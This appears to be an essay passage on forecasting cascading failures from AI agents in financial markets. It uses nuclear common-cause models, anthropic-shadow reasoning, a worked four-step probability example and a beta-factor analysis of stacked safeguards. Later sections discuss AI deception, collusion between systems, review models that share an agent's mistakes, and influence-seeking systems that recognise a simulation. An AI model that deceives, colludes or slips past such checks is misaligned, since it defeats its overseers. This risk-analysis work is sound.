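Nuclear engineers face the same choice with far better data. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how US engineers estimate the chance that a fault in one component also disables its duplicates. They used to start with one estimate for all kinds of component. When they gave each kind its own, the starting estimates for pumps and generators were 40% to 70% lower than the general one. The estimate for strainers, which filter debris out of water, was two to three times higher. The gaps usually narrowed once the engineers added the failure records for each component. Nobody has enough records of cascades to correct a poor choice of class this way.

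Even the nuclear data are becoming scarce. The plants averaged 32.8 of these shared failures a year between 1997 and 2001, but 3.3 a year between 2017 and 2020. The engineers use the latest 15 years of data because older cases describe equipment and practices that have since changed. Language-model agents have not existed for 15 years, so a forecaster of AI failures cannot draw on a record that long.

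Famous cases also mislead anyone estimating how often a shock leads to a cascade. A cascade followed a shock in both 1987 and 2010, so those two cases alone would give a rate of 100%. The reference class should include days with equally bad news when automated sellers did nothing unusual, but there are no official inquiries into those days.

### What past recoveries can show

Society recovered from every past cascade that a forecaster can study. If it had failed to recover from one, there might be nobody able to make forecasts now. So the record could look reassuring even if cascades are very dangerous.

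*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) describes the general form of this worry for natural disasters. Suppose a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in any million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 have an eruption in the first million years. Humanity survives on 50 of those, and on the 500 without an eruption. Only 50 of the 550 surviving planets, or one in 11, have an eruption in their records. The true risk is 5.5 times the rate in the survivors' records.

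Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survivors can also use their own survival as evidence. If eruptions came in half of all periods, a planet would have a 0.3% chance of lasting ten periods (0.55¹⁰). If they came in one period in 11, the chance would be 43%. Long survival is therefore strong evidence of a low rate. Thomas shows that this cancels the bias in the records, so a long history is about as reliable as it looks. A Martian whose existence never depended on Earth's volcanoes would reach the same estimate from the same records.

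Thomas's reply seems right to the extent that it applies, though it rests on a disputed view about how people should reason from the fact that they exist. But it depends on a long history, and the history of cascades is short. If each of the four failures above had a 5% chance of being unrecoverable, all four would end in recovery 81% of the time. If the chance were 20%, all four would still end in recovery 41% of the time. Four recoveries therefore favour the lower figure by only about two to one.

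Even a thousand recoveries from cascades caused by programs that people could switch off with little disruption, as with portfolio insurance, would be weak evidence about agents that also run the payments and the repairs.

### Four conditional steps

It helps to split the forecast into steps, because evidence may support one step and have no bearing on another. For a forecast about correlated failure, four are enough:

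1. A common trigger occurs during the year, such as a war, a disaster or a serious cyberattack.
2. Given the trigger, many systems respond in a way that makes things worse.
3. Given that response, nobody stops it in time.
4. Given all of this, society cannot restore what it has lost.

The probability for the year is the product of the four numbers. Each is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, so the third is the chance of failing to stop a harmful response during a war or cyberattack. That chance is probably higher than it would be on an ordinary day.

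The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic. The first column uses history alone, the second assumes learned agents make matters worse, and the third assumes they stabilize the system.

| Step | History alone | Agents make it worse | Agents steady the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common trigger | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Harmful shared response | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Not stopped in time | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
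| No recovery | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Probability per year | 0.0003 | 0.006 | 0.0001 |

History alone gives a probability of about one in 3,300 each year. The second column gives one in 167, which is about twenty times as high, although no single input rose by more than a factor of four. The third column gives one in 10,000.

Even the historical column is partly guesswork. At those rates, 40 years would bring eight triggers and about one harmful shared response (8 × 0.1 = 0.8), so a forecaster could roughly check the first two numbers against the past. The expected number of responses that nobody stopped in time would be only 0.24, and the number without recovery 0.012, so the past offers almost no check on the last two.

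### Which findings would justify each change

The example leaves the first number, for the trigger, unchanged because wars and natural disasters do not become more common when agents manage savings. AI could make cyberattacks more common, however. *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) quotes the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, as saying that Anthropic may have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open" with its Mythos model. A forecaster who expects AI to double the frequency of all triggers should double the first number, which doubles the result in every column.

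**The shared response.** In the experiment by Ross and colleagues, false comments made agents that had been correcting prices distort them instead, which is a reason to raise this number. The experiment does not justify raising it for every trigger. Suppose a third of triggers send the same misleading information to all agents, and agents respond harmfully to 70% of those. If they respond harmfully to 10% of the other triggers, as older systems did, the number is (1/3 × 0.7) + (2/3 × 0.1) = 0.3. The 70% is still a guess. Ross and colleagues ran each condition only three times, and they leave open whether other fields would show the same pattern.

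*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) supports lowering the number. It found that language models priced an asset near its proper value and showed little tendency to form bubbles, while human traders in the same kind of market consistently produced them. The difference persisted after shocks to the dividend and when the models had traded before. However, five of the 15 models that Saxena and colleagues tested did produce bubbles, so the reduction applies only if the models in use resemble the ten that did not.

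"Steady" also needs a definition. In the market that Ross and colleagues simulated, the price became more volatile as the agents' share grew, even with ordinary, mixed comments, but it also stayed closer to its true value. A forecaster concerned with lasting mispricing would count that as an improvement, though one concerned with sudden moves that set off stop-loss orders might not.

**Stopping in time.** A 0.5 probability of stopping too late would be reasonable if staff were too late in half of a set of unannounced drills, and a higher probability would be reasonable if those drills took place on quiet days. A probability of 0.2 would need evidence that an automatic stop works on slow falls as well as fast ones, and that staff are allowed to disconnect agents before they have a diagnosis.

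**Recovery.** Raising this number from 0.05 to 0.2 requires evidence about the recovery steps, such as a trial day without agents on which most essential payments were not made. The third column stays at 0.05 because a forecaster can't infer from good trading behaviour whether a hospital could work without its agents.

All these numbers also depend on how much work agents do. According to Bruce, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said on 1 April that financial firms had not yet deployed agents in ways that posed a risk to the whole system. This is a reason to keep a forecast for the coming year close to the historical column and to give the other two columns more weight in later years, when agents may do more.

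### How much depends on guesses

A forecaster who is unsure which column is right can give each a weight. With 50% on history, 20% on the worse case and 30% on the steady case, the probability is

(0.5 × 0.0003) + (0.2 × 0.006) + (0.3 × 0.0001) = 0.00138 a year.

The worse case accounts for 87% of that total. If the forecaster moved half of the worse case's weight to the historical column, the total would drop to 0.00081. The total depends mostly on the forecaster's judgement of how likely agents are to make matters much worse, which no existing experiment measures.

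The steps should be multiplied within each column before averaging across the columns, because the bad values probably go together. Organisations that have handed most of their work to similar agents are likely to see more shared responses, have fewer people to stop them and find it harder to recover. Averaging each step across the columns first treats these three uncertainties as unrelated. The averages are 0.125 for the shared response, 0.31 for failing to stop it and 0.08 for no recovery. Multiplied by 0.2 for the trigger, they give 0.00062, less than half of the correct figure.

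### Safeguards that fail together

Treating related failures as independent causes a much larger error when a forecast multiplies the failure rates of several safeguards. Suppose a company has five safeguards: tests before release, a second model that reviews the agent's actions, a spending limit, a human supervisor and an off switch. Each fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, all five fail together with probability 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion.

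Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to correct this figure. It assumes that a fraction β of each safeguard's failures come from a common cause that disables all of them, and that the rest are independent. For n safeguards that each fail with probability q,

P(all fail) ≈ βq + [(1 − β)q]ⁿ.

If β is 0.1, the first term is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and the second is too small to matter. All five safeguards therefore fail together about once in 1,000 cases, ten million times as often as the independent calculation suggests. Two safeguards would give 0.00108, so adding the other three reduces the risk by less than 8%, while halving β would reduce it by half.

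The model pessimistically assumes that a common cause disables every component in a group. Ma and colleagues use a more detailed version that records how many components each fault disables. Of the 13 common-cause failures at nuclear plants between 2017 and 2020, only two disabled the whole group.

Their figures also show that the shared fraction depends on the cause. For one type of pump failure, they estimate that about 1.1% of all faults disable both pumps of a pair. For faults with an environmental cause, such as fire or debris, the share is 3.5%. The engineers trust these estimates by cause less than their estimates by component, because the former mix data from different kinds of equipment. Still, a forecaster considering a war or a cyberattack needs a figure for external shocks, and an average over all faults is likely to be too low.

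For AI safeguards, β could be well above a tenth. The second model in the example may share many of the agent's mistakes, and the supervisor may rely on that model's reports.

### Whether alignment techniques fail together

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) examine how far this problem affects alignment techniques, methods for making AI systems behave as people intend. They judge whether each of seven techniques might fail under seven conditions, including deceptive behaviour that emerges early in training, collusion between AI systems, and sudden jumps in ability.

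The three techniques easiest to use today have nearly the same weaknesses. One trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, another uses ratings from an AI system, and the third has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. Dung and Mai judged all three vulnerable to the same five conditions, so a company that uses all of them may have something closer to one safeguard than to three.

AI debate and representation engineering complement each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, which should expose a deceptive system. Representation engineering finds and changes patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty. It could miss early deception, but it should resist collusion and emergent misalignment, which debate is vulnerable to. Together they cover almost every condition on the list, although Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable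 general system trained through debate.

The last two techniques share few weaknesses with the rest, but they perform so much worse or need so much human labour that companies may not use them. One is Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and answers questions without pursuing goals. The other is iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems.

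All seven techniques except Scientist AI could fail if a model generalizes incorrectly from its alignment training, for example by behaving well only in situations like those it trained on. Christiano's scenario depends on the same condition.

Dung and Mai reached these verdicts by argument and call their analysis exploratory. Some verdicts are shaky. For example, they list iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion in their table, but write in their discussion that it may be prone to both. Two techniques can also share a weakness without failing in the same cases, so β cannot be estimated from the table. The table is still a good reason for a forecaster not to multiply the failure rates of the three common techniques.

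The analysis covers only methods that shape the model itself. A spending limit enforced by separate software works the same way whatever the model has learned, so it may add more protection than a fourth training technique, even if it fails more often.

### Errors in both directions

Some errors arise before the forecaster examines any cases. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) discusses the optimizer's curse, in which the highest of a set of uncertain estimates tend to be too high. Suppose 20 risks each have a true probability of one in 1,000, and each estimate may be off by up to a factor of ten in either direction. The highest estimate will probably be close to one in 100 by chance. Someone who studies AI cascades because they topped such a list should expect the original estimate to be too high, especially if it was among the least certain.

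The number of steps can bias a forecast too. Ten probabilities of 0.8 multiply to about 0.11, so a forecaster can make almost anything look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps. A detailed story can make an outcome look too likely, because each added detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told.

| Error | Effect on the estimate | How it shows in a written forecast |
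|---|---|---|
| Counting only famous disasters | Too high | Every past case on the list ended in a crash |
| Treating agreement as harm | Too high | A figure for how often models agree, with nothing about whether they were right |
| Trusting a vivid story | Too high | A long chain of events, with one probability for the whole and none for the parts |
| Using one finding twice | Too high | The same experiment appears as the reason for raising two steps |
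| Taking the top risk from a ranking | Too high | A figure copied from the list that drew attention to the risk |
| Treating recovery as a law | Too low | "Markets have always bounced back" |
| Multiplying safeguards | Too low | "Five layers, each 99% reliable" |
| Using figures from calm periods | Too low | An average accuracy with no separate figure for crises |
| Dividing the event too finely | Too low | Ten or more steps, each of them likely, and a tiny result |
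| Relying on retired models | Either | No model names or versions beside the test results |

Using one finding twice is the hardest of these errors to spot, because both uses can look sensible. Suppose a test shows that agents all sell within four minutes. The forecaster raises the estimate for the second step because the agents sold together, and for the third because four minutes is too short for staff to respond. Both changes are legitimate if the earlier estimate for the third step assumed slower selling. If that estimate already came from drills with a four-minute fault, the forecaster has counted the speed twice.

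### What Project Logos could settle

*Project Logos*, which the Bank for International Settlements launched with the Bank of England and the Bundesbank on 4 June 2026, may provide better evidence on the second step. It will simulate a financial market in which some asset managers follow written rules and others run on language models. Researchers will compare how the two kinds divide money between investments under the same conditions and how they respond to limits, and will examine what makes their decisions more or less alike.

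This is close to the comparison a forecaster wants. Most earlier experiments instead compared agents with people, random traders or other agents. A poster for BIS's *Project Logos* also lists plans to study how shocks grow under stress and to test ways of changing the agents' behaviour. The planned products are a working prototype and a report.

The results could show whether language-model managers sell together more than rule-based ones after the same shock, and which shared features cause them to. They will depend on which rules the researchers choose for comparison. Agents would look safer than managers that all use portfolio insurance, but more dangerous than managers that hold a fixed mix of shares and bonds. A useful report would compare agents with several sets of rules and include repeat tests on new models as firms adopt them.

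The project could not settle the other three steps. A simulated market cannot show how often wars or cyberattacks will occur, whether tired staff will disconnect an agent in time, or whether a country can make payments without its agents. It is also a poor test for influence-seeking systems, which might recognise it as a simulation.

A forecaster can decide now how far each possible result should move the estimate. Suppose the project has an 80% chance of finding more joint selling by language-model managers if agents make matters worse, and a 40% chance if they do not. That finding would raise the weight on the worse case from 20% to 33%, and the annual probability in the example from 0.00138 to about 0.0022. If the project did not find it, the weight would drop to 8% and the probability to about 0.0007.
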